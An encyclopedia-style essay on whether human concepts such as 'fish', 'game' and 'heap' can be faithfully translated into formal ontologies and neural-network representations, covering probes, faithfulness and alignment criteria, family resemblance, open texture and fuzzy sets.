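# Whether human concepts can be translated faithfully into machine representations and back

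## Concepts, formal languages and the vectors inside networks

People sort the world with concepts such as "fish", "game" or "honest", while computers work with logical formulas, database entries and long lists of numbers. Whether anything is lost in translating between the two is an old question in philosophy and a practical one in artificial intelligence (AI). It arises in both directions. A person may want to put a concept into a form that a machine can apply, without changing what the concept covers or what follows from it. Or people may want to know which of their concepts, if any, corresponds to something a machine has learned from data. Philosophers looked for exact definitions of everyday concepts long before computers existed. Interpreting what a machine has learned became pressing with neural networks, programs that learn from examples and whose inner workings no one writes down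 in advance.

### What a concept is

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views: a concept is a mental representation, something like a word in the head; an ability, such as being able to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them; or an abstract object, a meaning that many thinkers can grasp. Michael Dummett, who held the ability view, objected that a word in the head would itself need interpreting and so explains nothing. Defenders of mental representations reply that abilities alone do not explain how people can have endlessly many new thoughts. Dummett's objection also applies to machines, since someone still has to explain what a symbol such as FISH in a database means.

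There is much less dispute about what concepts do. Here, a concept is a way of grouping things that supports recognising, inferring and acting. Someone with the concept "fish" can pick out the trout in a pond, expects it to die out of water, and buys a tank to keep it in. The grouping doesn't need a name. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people seem to have concepts for which they have no word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a concept in neural networks as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, with or without a human description.

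A concept's *extension* is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "fish" is all fish. A rule or a skill fixes the extension, and logicians call the rule's list of defining properties the *intent*. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) describes formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that treats a concept as a matched pair of intent and extension. The intent contains exactly the properties that everything in the extension shares, and the extension contains exactly the things that have all those properties. Suppose the world contains only a trout, a shark, a whale and a sparrow, and the only properties are being a vertebrate, living in water and breathing by gills. The intent with all three properties has the extension {trout, shark}. Removing gill-breathing from the intent adds the whale to the extension.

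The rule for applying a concept differs from its extension, the set of things the concept covers. In an aquarium with only trout and sharks, a rule for fish that includes gills and the same rule without gills pick out the same animals, so checking those animals cannot distinguish the rules. People can also use a concept while holding a partly wrong rule for it. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles still has beliefs about arthritis, and the Open Encyclopedia concludes that the information people store with a concept does not determine what it refers to in any straightforward way. A concept also involves more than its extension. Trout and eels are equally fish, but Otsuka reports from the psychological literature that people classify eels more slowly and less reliably.

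People disagree even about which animals the word "fish" covers. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, the Oxford English Dictionary gives a popular sense that includes any animal living exclusively in water, and a scientific sense restricted to cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. The difference mattered in a New York court case about a statute that required the inspection of "fish oils". An oil merchant named Judd had bought three uninspected kegs of sperm whale oil. According to Phillips's *Cetacean semantics*, a leading naturalist testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is, but in 1818 the jury sided with the inspector. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, in *On Whales and Fish*, call the verdict shocking to most people then and now, though some scholars find nothing puzzling in it. Modern evolutionary classification recognises only groups that contain everything descended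 from a single ancestral group, and a lecture summary from the Collège de France points out that "fish" is not one of them. Anyone translating the concept therefore has to choose first which animals it covers.

### Symbols under exact rules

A *formal language* has a fixed set of symbols, a grammar that determines which strings of them count as statements, and rules for deriving statements from other statements. Logic is the oldest example. Others include database languages and the proof languages in which mathematicians write proofs for a program to check.

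Such a language needs an *ontology*, which is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a person or system uses to describe the world. Computer scientists also use the word for a file that specifies such a set. According to Fumagalli, Baratella and colleagues in *Computational Approaches to Concepts Representation*, most of them define it as "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". "Formal" here means that a machine can read the specification, and "shared" means that a group of people agree on the conceptualization.

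"Fish" has an entry in several ontologies. The Laboratory for Applied Ontology's *Class FISH*, from an Italian research group, makes fish a subclass of vertebrates and adds an axiom. In standard notation, where ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then", it comes to this:

Fish(x) → ∃a (Component(x, a) ∧ ColdBlood(a))
 ∧ ∃b (Embodies(x, b) ∧ Breathing(b) ∧ ∃c (EmbodiedIn(b, c) ∧ Gills(c)))
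 ∧ ∃d (LivesIn(x, d) ∧ Water(d))

In words, the axiom is that if x is a fish, then x has cold blood as a component, breathes by gills, and lives in water. These are necessary conditions, which every fish must meet, but they are not sufficient, so a program that finds a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills in a pond cannot conclude that it is a fish. It could be an axolotl, a salamander that keeps its gills for life and meets every condition. To turn the axiom into a definition, the implication would have to run both ways, with a further condition that excludes the axolotl.

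What a machine gains from this form shows when rules follow one another. SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, is a large general-purpose ontology. SUMO files fish under cold-blooded vertebrates, and SUMO's *Fish* page shows these in turn under vertebrates, with an axiom that every vertebrate has a spinal column. Given the single fact that specimen 12 is a fish, a program can proceed as follows:

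1. Specimen 12 is a fish, and every fish is a cold-blooded vertebrate, so specimen 12 is a cold-blooded vertebrate.
2. Every cold-blooded vertebrate is a vertebrate, so specimen 12 is a vertebrate.
3. Every vertebrate has a spinal column, so specimen 12 has a spinal column.

No step requires knowledge of fish. The program matches the form of one line against that of another, and a second program can check the result in the same way. For description logics, the family of languages underlying the web's standard ontology language, OWL, a procedure is guaranteed to reach a yes or no answer in finite time.

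The guarantee covers the inference steps but not the premises. SUMO's plain-English note on fish explicitly includes the hagfish, an eel-shaped scavenger with a flexible rod instead of a proper backbone. Applying the three steps to a hagfish leads to the conclusion that it has a spinal column. Every inference is valid, but the conclusion is wrong, at least on a strict reading of "spinal column".

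The notes in English don't affect the inference either. A database record for "Fish" at the German science library TIB consists of properties and their values, one of which is a full dictionary-style definition. A program can store and display that definition, but a reasoner that works only from the formal links can't use it. Somebody has to write those links and choose which experts to follow. The Fish Ontology on AgroPortal, a repository for agricultural ontologies, is meant to classify specimens automatically from their attributes. According to its description, the taxonomy it mostly follows is one of many alternative interpretations. Otsuka describes getting such knowledge out of human experts as one of the main obstacles in early AI research.

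### Vectors learned from data

The other machine-friendly form avoids that labour because the machine learns its own representation from examples. A *neural network* consists of many simple units, called *neurons*, each of which holds a number. Weighted connections link them, and each neuron's influence on the next is its number multiplied by the connection's weight. Neurons are arranged in *layers*. An input layer takes in data such as the pixels of a photograph, hidden layers transform the numbers, and an output layer gives the answer. In training, a procedure called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error on an example, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

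The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its *activation*. With three neurons in the layer, an activation is a list of three numbers, which one can picture as a point in ordinary space. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space, and how far an activation extends along it can stand for a concept. Take the direction ⅓ × (2, −1, 2), where the factor ⅓ gives the vector length 1. The score is the sum of the products, number by number. The activations below are invented for the sake of the arithmetic:

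| Animal | Activation | Score along the "fish" direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trout | (3, 0, 3) | ⅓ × (6 − 0 + 6) = 4 |
| Eel | (2, 1, 3) | ⅓ × (4 − 1 + 6) = 3 |
| Whale | (2, 4, 3) | ⅓ × (4 − 4 + 6) = 2 |
| Sparrow | (0, 3, 0) | ⅓ × (0 − 3 + 0) = −1 |

With a threshold of 2.5, trout and eel count as fish and the whale does not. With a threshold of 1.5, the whale also counts, as the New York jury decided. Because scores vary by degree, they can represent the eel as a less typical fish than the trout, but they determine an extension only once someone chooses a threshold.

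Vectors suit machines because a program can compare, add and adjust them with arithmetic. The trout, for example, lies about 1.4 units from the eel and 5.2 from the sparrow. Adding one copy of the fish direction to the whale's activation raises its score from 2 to 3, above the threshold of 2.5. Vectors can also be adjusted by training. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from activations, often just a direction, a threshold and a curve that turns the score into a probability. With the usual curve, 1/(1 + e^−(score − 2.5)), the eel has a 0.62 probability of being a fish. The right answer is 1, so the error is 0.38. The standard update multiplies the eel's activation by the error and by a small step size, here 0.1, and adds the result to the probe's weights, which become about (0.74, −0.30, 0.78). The eel's score rises to about 3.5 and its probability to 0.74.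 By repeating this update over thousands of labelled examples, the probe learns a direction for fish without anyone having to define the word.

Real activations are longer. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied "fish" in both of its forms at once. In WordNet, a hand-built database of English words linked by "is a", fish sits below animal, and animal below organism. In the language model Gemma 2B, and in vectors built by the older word2vec method, fish is a list of 2,048 numbers. The word2vec numbers come from counting. For each pair of words i and j, the method in effect starts from

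M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other and PᵢPⱼ is what chance alone would give. Words that meet exactly as often as chance predicts get 0, and words that meet three times as often get 1. The vectors then summarise the whole table of such values. In a small family tree of organisms, Nava and Wyart found that one of the main axes of variation put plants and animals on opposite sides, and that the next axes separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. Much of the tree that lexicographers wrote by hand was there again in numbers learned from text. Their explanation is modest. Words close together in the tree tend to occur together in writing, and that is enough to produce the pattern, with no special machinery for hierarchy. The vector for "fish", on this account, reflects how people write about fish. Whether concepts in large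 networks generally take the form of directions is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

A *feature* is a candidate unit of what a network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. It may be a direction, a more complicated shape or a single neuron, though neurons often respond to several things that look unrelated. Researchers use the word loosely. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which "feature" means something in the world, such as a cat's whiskers, and others, sometimes from the same paper, in which it means something inside the network. To address this, the essay uses a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. In the example above, the vehicle is ⅓ × (2, −1, 2) and the content is whatever that direction tracks. Establishing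 the content takes separate evidence, because if every fish in the training photographs was in water, the direction may well track water.

### From human to machine, and from machine to human

One question is whether people can put a given human concept into formulas or vectors so that the machine's version behaves as the concept does. Another is whether people can explain a given piece of a machine's representation in concepts they can use. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping regions, with some concepts found only on one side. They assume this without trying to prove it, and they expect that even concepts in the overlap would differ on careful inspection.

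In the three-number network, a good answer to the first question does not settle the second. Suppose the fish direction sorts every animal correctly. The activations (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 1) both score 4 on it, but the network may still treat them differently, because the direction covers only one of the three dimensions. In a layer with 2,048 numbers, one direction leaves 2,047 dimensions untranslated, and some of what they hold may match no human concept.

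Hewitt and his collaborators teach a language model a new word by training only the vector for that word. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts a later experiment in which they trained such a word to produce one-sentence answers. When they asked the model what the word meant, it gave "lack" as a synonym. That explains nothing to a person, yet the model's replies did become much shorter when the researchers asked for "a lack answer". The trained word had conveyed the human concept to the model, but the synonym that came back worked only on the model.

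Translation can also fail in the other direction. Researchers may find the part of a network that computes some property and describe it correctly, yet still be unable to use it to make the system follow a rule about that property. Barez and colleagues stress that confirming a mechanism by experiment does not guarantee reliable control, because the behaviour may also depend on parts no one has identified.

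Much practical work in AI depends on one of these translations. Instructions such as "do not mislead the customer" go from human to machine, as do specifications that list what a system must never do. New York's legislators could write "fish oils" and leave a jury to decide whether that included whale oil. Someone writing a rule for a program has to settle such cases beforehand or accept whatever the program does. In an audit, the translation goes from machine to human, as inspectors examine activations and report whether a model was reasoning deceptively. Barez and colleagues note that if a probe signals deception, someone still has to intervene on the network to find out whether it was a false alarm.

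## What makes a translation faithful

A probe can label every fish in a test set correctly and still track water. To say what is wrong with such a probe, one needs a stricter standard than correct labels. A *faithful translation* is a mapping between concepts and representations that passes four tests:

- *Same extension.* The concept and its image in the machine cover the same things, at least among the cases someone has checked.
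- *Same inferences.* If A implies B for people, the image of A implies the image of B.
- *Round trip.* Translating a concept into the machine's form and back returns the concept it started from.
- *Matching interventions.* A change on one side has the same effect, once translated, as the corresponding change on the other side.

A translation can pass some of these and fail others, and a small example is enough to see how.

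### A toy case with coloured tiles

Suppose a machine is trained to represent "round" using 100 tiles, of which 50 are red and round and 50 are blue and square. It learns a variable that is 1 for red tiles and 0 for blue ones, which matches "round" on every training tile. Now test the variable on 100 tiles with 25 of each combination of colour and shape. It is wrong about the 25 red squares and the 25 blue round tiles, so it does no better than a coin toss.

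An intervention on a single tile exposes the fault. If someone paints a blue square red, the variable goes from 0 to 1 even though the shape stays the same.

The inference test can miss the fault. People hold that nothing round is square. If the machine uses the value 0 for "square", that rule becomes "nothing red is blue", which is also true. The round trip can miss the fault too if the same dictionary is used in both directions, because "round" is translated as 1 and 1 is translated back as "round". A round trip is informative only if the translation back is independent of the original translation. Hewitt and his collaborators trained a word that the model translated back as "lack", which nobody could have learned from the researchers' own dictionary.

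Another variable reverses "round", with 0 for round tiles and 1 for squares. Reading 1 as "round" misclassifies every tile, but a dictionary that translates 0 as "round" classifies them all correctly, so the variable is faithful up to renaming. The dictionary has to be chosen before the test, because anyone who could reinterpret the values tile by tile could make any variable appear correct.

The other variable is 1 if a tile is round or red, and the machine uses it for both concepts. This preserves every implication that people accept but adds one that they reject, that everything red is round. This is a reason to run the inference test in both directions. No dictionary can translate the variable back correctly, because the value 1 would have to be translated sometimes as "round" and sometimes as "red".

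| Variable | Right on the 100 samples | Right on the 100 mixed tiles | Round trip | Someone paints a blue square red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if red | 100 | 50 | Passes with a shared dictionary | Changes, wrongly |
| 1 if square ("round" reversed) | 100 | 100 | Passes | Stays the same |
| 1 if round or red | 100 | 75 | Fails | Changes, wrongly |

Networks do learn variables like the first one. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a task in which a network sees two images of handwritten digits and receives only their sum as a label. The network can read every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2, so it gets the right sum for a 7 and a 3 while misreading both digits. One labelled image of each digit settles which reading is right, because only one assignment of digits fits those images. In practice, such remedies are less reliable. *Shortcuts and Identifiability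 in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that first compute concepts and then derive an answer from them. These networks can reach high accuracy with poor concepts even when researchers supply the step from concepts to answer in advance, and combining several remedies often failed to prevent this.

### The name transfer game

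The tile example assumes that somebody knows what "round" means. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, include that person in their mathematical model. In the model, underlying factors in the world produce an observation, such as a photograph, which a machine turns into numbers and a person turns into concepts. The person's concepts need not match the underlying factors. A colour-blind observer misses some of them, and most people who judge an apple's ripeness by its redness know little of the biology that makes it ripe. The translation therefore has to aim at a particular person's concepts, even where these differ from the true causes of what she sees.

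To decide whether it succeeds, Marconato and colleagues imagine a game. The person has a row of knobs, one for each of her concepts, and a display of the machine's numbers. She turns the "size" knob and watches. If she can work out which number responds, and how, she gives that number the name "size". The representation is *aligned* with her concepts if names transfer in this way for every number she wants to interpret. Formally, each such number M must have the form

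M = μ(C, N)

where C is one of her concepts, N is independent random noise, and μ is the rule that turns the value of the concept into the number. There are two conditions:

1. Only C moves M. As long as the size stays fixed, changes of colour or shape leave the size number as it was.
2. On average, M moves in one direction. As the size grows, the number always rises or always falls.

Researchers call the property in condition 1 *disentanglement*, and many have treated it as a sign of interpretability, but it isn't enough on its own. Suppose the sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2. Only size affects the number, yet a person who has seen it fall between sizes 1 and 2 will wrongly expect it to fall again at size 3. The sequence 4, 3, 2, 1 meets both conditions, so there is a principled reason to accept the reversed tile variable. The "round or red" variable fails condition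 1 because it responds to two knobs. The variable that tracks red meets both conditions for colour, which makes it a good translation of the wrong concept, and it would have been named correctly in the game.

A single rising or falling number suits quantities such as size better than categories or positions. For categories and positions, the paper relaxes the conditions and allows mixing within a block of related numbers. For instance, a machine may record an object's position as a distance and an angle, and a person who thinks in left–right and up–down can still follow. She must be able to invert the mapping and simulate it in her head. How complicated a mapping a person can simulate is a psychological question, which the paper acknowledges its definition does not settle.

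Alignment also rules out *leakage*, which is information in a concept's number beyond the concept itself. Suppose the number for "round" is 0.92 for red round tiles, 0.88 for blue round tiles, 0.12 for red squares and 0.08 for blue squares. A threshold of 0.5 classifies every tile correctly, so the number passes the extension test, but a program that reads the second decimal can recover the colour. Marconato and his co-authors measure leakage by how much the concept numbers improve the best possible prediction of something they should carry no information about. They score predictions by average log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the colours are split evenly, a predictor without the concept numbers can only guess and scores ln ½ ≈ −0.69, while one that reads the second decimal scores ln 1 = 0, so the leakage is 0.69.

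Alignment rules out this leakage. Repainting a tile without changing its shape cannot change an aligned "round" number. If an experimenter assigns colours independently of shape, the number therefore carries no information about colour, so no predictor that uses it can beat the guesser, and the leakage is zero. The theorem applies only to aligned representations, however, and a representation can be aligned on the training data but not elsewhere. In the paper's example, a network learns shape and size from figures that always sit in the centre of the image. When they later move towards the edges, the numbers for shape and size can reveal the figures' position, even though annotators had labelled every shape and size.

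The intervention test has a gap because it changes variables only on the person's side. A person knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. Imagine a machine with one aligned number for temperature and one for colour, but no link between the two. When someone heats the metal and takes a new photograph, both numbers change correctly. When an experimenter raises the temperature number inside the machine, the colour number does not change. The extensions match and the concepts survive the round trip, but the interventions do not match. Marconato and colleagues therefore also require *causal abstraction*, which means that changing a variable in the person's model and changing its counterpart in the machine must have matching effects. Researchers look for it in real networks by swapping activations between inputs.

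When a tool extracts concepts from a network after training, the mapping from the network to those concepts also needs checking. The extracted concepts may match the person's but misrepresent what the network uses, or they may describe the network accurately in terms nobody recognises. The paper uses "faithfulness" only for accuracy towards the network and "alignment" for the match with the person. People can rely on a translation only if it has both. Alignment also reduces the number of labelled examples needed to find a lossless mapping. For 20 yes-or-no concepts, an unaligned network representation may require up to 2²⁰ examples, over a million. With an aligned representation, the number grows only in proportion to the number of concepts, because changing each concept once is enough to find its counterpart.

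### Interpretability defined by symmetries

A *symmetry* is a transformation that leaves something unchanged, as turning a circle leaves its shape unchanged. In January 2026 Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, proposed to define interpretability by four symmetries. The central one, which *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) had already stated, concerns inference. A person can translate a model's input into her own terms and reason from there, or she can run the model and translate its output. Both routes should lead to the same place:

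h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x))

where m is the model, h is the person's reasoning and τ is the translation. Suppose a model sorts images of zeros and ones and gives the output 1 for the input (0, 0). Read the inputs as "is it a one?" and "is it red?", and the output as "is it even?". The model's route ends at "even". The person starts from "not a one", concludes that the image must be a zero, and also ends at "even".

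Barbiero and colleagues point out that this equation alone is too permissive, because a person may predict a model's outputs without understanding how it gets them. The equation also doesn't provide a way to find a good τ. They therefore add a condition called concept closure, under which a translation is sound if it preserves the matched pairs of formal concept analysis, here pairs of sentences and objects. For example, translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because the same objects satisfy both, but translating it as "un", French for "one", is not, even if some of the black objects are ones.

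The condition extends from single words to whole theories, a theory being a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. Suppose A implies B, so that every possible thing that is A is also B. If A and its translation are true of exactly the same things, and so are B and its translation, then the translation of A implies the translation of B. Whatever followed in the old language follows in the new one. So a match of extensions over all possible cases guarantees a match of inferences. The two tests come apart in practice because nobody checks all possible cases. As Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, note, success on training samples guarantees nothing about unseen ones. Even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels come in 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰. (They put this above the number of atoms in the observable universe.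 It is far below, but still hopeless to check.)

The paper's solution is another symmetry, which requires the model to keep only the information it needs for the task. If five yes-or-no concepts suffice, there are only 32 combinations to check. But this moves the difficulty to the step from pixels to concepts, where the tile variable went wrong. The paper claims that concept bottleneck models, which must predict a list of human concepts before they answer, satisfy concept closure by construction. That seems too generous. Such a model has a slot labelled "round", but the label doesn't determine what the slot responds to on new inputs, and leakage occurs even with full annotation.

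The remaining symmetry requires the model to have a form that the user can reason with. For example, a model might answer yes when exactly one of two properties is present. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it, because if either property alone pushes the sum past the threshold, both together push it further. A researcher who can also subtract a correction when both are present can reproduce it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a later statement of the approach, gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which may have an exact meaning but still be more than anyone can process.

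### Absolute or relative to a purpose

On the symmetry account, the same model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student. Barbiero and colleagues accept this. Their equations include a term for the user, so one general definition can give different results for different users. There is a good case for making faithfulness relative to a purpose as well. If the workshop makes only red round tiles and blue squares, a colour sensor sorts them perfectly. Marconato and colleagues observe that people communicate well enough without fully agreeing on what their words mean, and they let the application determine how much mismatch is tolerable. An explanation of why an apple counts as ripe needs "red" to match but not "blue". Some concepts also have no single extension to be faithful to until a purpose is specified. The New York jury and the naturalist who testified before it could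 both have been right about "fish", the jury for inspecting oil and the naturalist for zoology. Rudolf Carnap made similarity to the old concept only one of several standards for an exact replacement.

The case for an absolute standard starts from the fact that painting a square tile red changes the variable whatever the tiles are for. When the workshop buys more paint, the sensor begins to fail, although the sensor itself has not changed. Someone who had called it a colour detector could have predicted this, but judging it faithful for the job gave no warning. A relative standard can also become empty. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that, under their 2025 definition, any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable user. If both can be chosen after seeing the machine, no machine can fail the test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to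 Generalise* (2026) objects to the symmetry proposal in particular, because researchers who favour structure that people find natural may overlook structure that affects what the model does.

The absolute view seems right about the results of the tests, and the relative view about which tests to run. Once someone has specified whose concept is at issue, which cases count and which changes the translation must survive, whether it passes is a matter of fact. The translation's purpose determines those choices and how many errors are acceptable. For sorting tiles, the list of cases is short. An auditor looking for deception in a model can't list the relevant situations beforehand, so the range of cases has to be very wide, and a standard relative to that purpose is almost as strict as an absolute one.

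## Putting ordinary concepts into exact definitions

One argument concludes that ordinary concepts can never pass these tests once someone has written them in a formal language. It has two premises:

1. Formal concepts have sharp, fixed conditions. Their rules give a yes or a no for every object, and the rules stay the same when new cases turn up.
2. Ordinary concepts such as "fish", "game" and "heap" have no such conditions.

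Any formal version of an ordinary concept changes it. To conclude that formalising a concept distorts it, we must also assume that every change is a distortion.

### How sharp formal concepts are

The first premise fits symbolic AI, the tradition of writing knowledge down in logic. Fumagalli and colleagues describe its concepts as explicit representations whose form need not resemble how anyone learns the concept or recognises an instance. The premise also fits the classical view in psychology, which holds that a concept is a list of properties that all its members have and nothing else has in full. Smith and Medin (1981) point out that on this view one summary description covers the whole class, so a robin, a chicken and a pet canary all fit the same description of a bird.

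Formal languages can express more than lists of properties that every member must have. A program can apply the rule "has at least three of these five properties" even if no property belongs to every member, and it can assign degrees of membership instead of a yes or no. A rule's sharpness also depends on its inputs. If a record marks an animal as cold-blooded, aquatic and a vertebrate, a rule for fish gives a definite answer. But someone has to decide whether to mark a mudskipper, which spends much of its life on mudflats, as aquatic. Formal definitions are fully sharp only in pure mathematics, where the objects are as exact as the rules.

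### Games, birds and bookends

The best-known case for the second premise is Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of "game" in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked what board games, card games, ball games and children's singing games have in common, and told his readers to look and see instead of assuming that there must be something. Chess has a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall has none, and patience has no opponent. According to Wittgenstein, games are connected by overlapping similarities, which he called *family resemblance* because build, features and eye colour recur among the members of a family in the same way.

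Family resemblance alone does not rule out an exact definition. Suppose there are only four games, with the properties AB, BC, CD and DA. No property belongs to all of them, yet the rule "at least two of A, B, C and D" covers them all. Now suppose a fifth game has property A and a new property, E. People may well accept it as a game because it resembles the first, in which case the rule wrongly excludes it. Bernard Suits thought that games do have a common core, and in *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. His definition fits golf very well but does not fit ring-a-ring o' roses very well.

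Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, studied the idea experimentally. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she collected ratings of how good an example each item was of its category, for ten everyday categories including birds, fruit and furniture. Psychologists call such a rating the item's *typicality*. In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Mervis tested an explanation for typicality in six experiments. In two of them, subjects listed the attributes of items that already had ratings. Items whose attributes were shared by many other members of their category tended to have higher ratings, and the correlations were strong.

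As an invented example of such a score, take a robin, a sparrow, a hawk and a penguin. All four lay eggs, three fly, two sing and one swims. If each attribute is worth as many points as there are birds that have it, the robin and the sparrow each score 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, the hawk 4 + 3 = 7 and the penguin 4 + 1 = 5. The robin and the sparrow are the most typical because they have the most in common with the other birds. Rosch and Mervis also expected typical members to share few attributes with other categories, so swimming would make the penguin less typical, since fish swim too.

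These results show that people consider some members of a category better examples than others, which a list of necessary properties leaves out, but they don't show that the category has no exact boundary. A penguin may be a poor example of a bird, but it is still a bird. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found that people also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has an exact definition.

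Stronger evidence comes from asking people yes-or-no questions. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked 30 Princeton undergraduates in two separate sessions whether items belonged to categories. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about bookends, and many changed their own answers between sessions. Noba's *Categories and Concepts* summarises data from James Hampton that contain many such cases. People narrowly accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and narrowly rejected sponges, with no obvious break between members and nonmembers. Any yes-or-no rule for furniture must either include or exclude bookends, so it gives a stable answer where people have none. This supports the second premise, but only for borderline cases.

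### Heaps and giant cats

The *sorites paradox*, an ancient puzzle, derives a contradiction from the lack of a boundary. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. After 9,999 removals, then, the single remaining grain is still a heap. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject the starting point or one of the steps, but no particular step looks false. Philosophers call words that allow such a series *vague*.

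Some of them, the epistemicists, accept that one grain makes the difference but say that nobody can find out which. If they are right, "heap" has a sharp boundary and the second premise is false for it. A programmer would still have to write down a number with no way to check it, and most people would just choose one. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres.

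Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher from the Vienna Circle, thought that any such agreement would still leave another kind of gap. In a 1945 paper he imagined seeing a cat, stroking it and hearing it purr, and later finding that it grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. He asked whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Shapiro and Roberts define this idea by saying that a predicate P has *open texture* if there could be an object for which neither the established use of P nor the facts settle whether P applies. People know about a vague word's borderline cases and can draw a line through them, but with open texture nobody knows in advance where a line will be needed.

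Real cases do arise that the established use of a word does not settle. People could long assume that the woman who produces an egg cell also carries the child. Once medicine made it possible for these to be two different women, the established use of "mother" did not settle which of them was the mother. A database with a single field for the mother would have worked well for years and then had no correct entry for such a case. "Planet" has a similar history. Waismann offered "a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock definition. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, recounts that when astronomers discovered Eris, an icy object more massive than Pluto, they could not tell whether it was a tenth planet, and in 2006 they adopted a new definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto.

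Waismann faces two main objections. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* (2025), argues that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Even if we can never be certain that the animal next door is a cat, it doesn't follow that the meaning of "cat" is incomplete. The second objection comes from Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, who held that words such as "gold" refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples. Waismann had asked what people would say of a substance that passed every test for gold but gave off a new radiation. On their view, science can discover whether it is gold, because its underlying nature already determines the answer.

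If that view is correct, some everyday words have much more exact extensions than their users could state. Shapiro and Roberts leave the metaphysics open but doubt that the view covers all of ordinary usage. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges, and nothing about the tomato makes either grouping wrong. The same goes for "fish". Hampton (1998) notes that the average person's concept of fish is not the one biologists define.

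### Membership by degrees

If ordinary boundaries are gradual, a formal language can have gradual ones too. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh proposed *fuzzy sets*, in which each thing x belongs to a set F to a degree c_F(x) between 0 and 1. The usual rules for combining degrees are:

- not F: 1 − c_F(x)
- F and G: the smaller of c_F(x) and c_G(x)
- F or G: the larger of c_F(x) and c_G(x)

Degrees of membership give an attractive treatment of the sorites. Suppose n grains are a heap to degree n/10,000. Each step of the argument removes one grain and lowers the degree by only 0.0001, which is why every step looks true, but the losses add up, and a single grain is a heap only to degree 0.0001. However, this definition is more precise than the ordinary concept ever was. Someone has to decide that 5,000 grains are a heap to degree 0.5 and not 0.43.

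Combining concepts causes more trouble. In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith considered the guppy, a small aquarium fish. If a guppy is a typical pet to degree 0.4 and a typical fish to degree 0.5, the rule for "and" allows it to be a typical pet fish to a degree of at most 0.4. Yet most people would call a guppy a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish.

At first this rested on the two authors' own intuitions. Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory*, therefore tested it on 48 pictured objects. One group of 20 people rated how well each picture exemplified an adjective such as "brown", another 20 did the same for a noun such as "apple", and a further 20 rated the combination. The scale had ten points. These are the averages for pictures that fitted the adjective, with an apple standing for each type:

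| Type of combination | Adjective | Noun | Combination | Limit under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsliced apple (adjective irrelevant to being an apple) | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 | 7.25 |
| Red apple (adjective counts in favour) | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 | 7.81 |
| Brown apple (adjective counts against) | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 | 3.54 |

The minimum rule failed for all three types, and for the brown apple it was off by nearly half the scale. Other formulas do no better. Multiplying the degrees gives the guppy 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is even further from people's judgments. Averaging fails because an average must lie between the two ratings, and 8.52 is above both. Taking the larger value works for the first two rows but fails for the third, and it leaves no obvious rule for "or". The minimum rule held for pictures that did not fit the adjective, such as a brown apple rated as a red apple,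 but those ratings were so close to zero that they hardly tested it.

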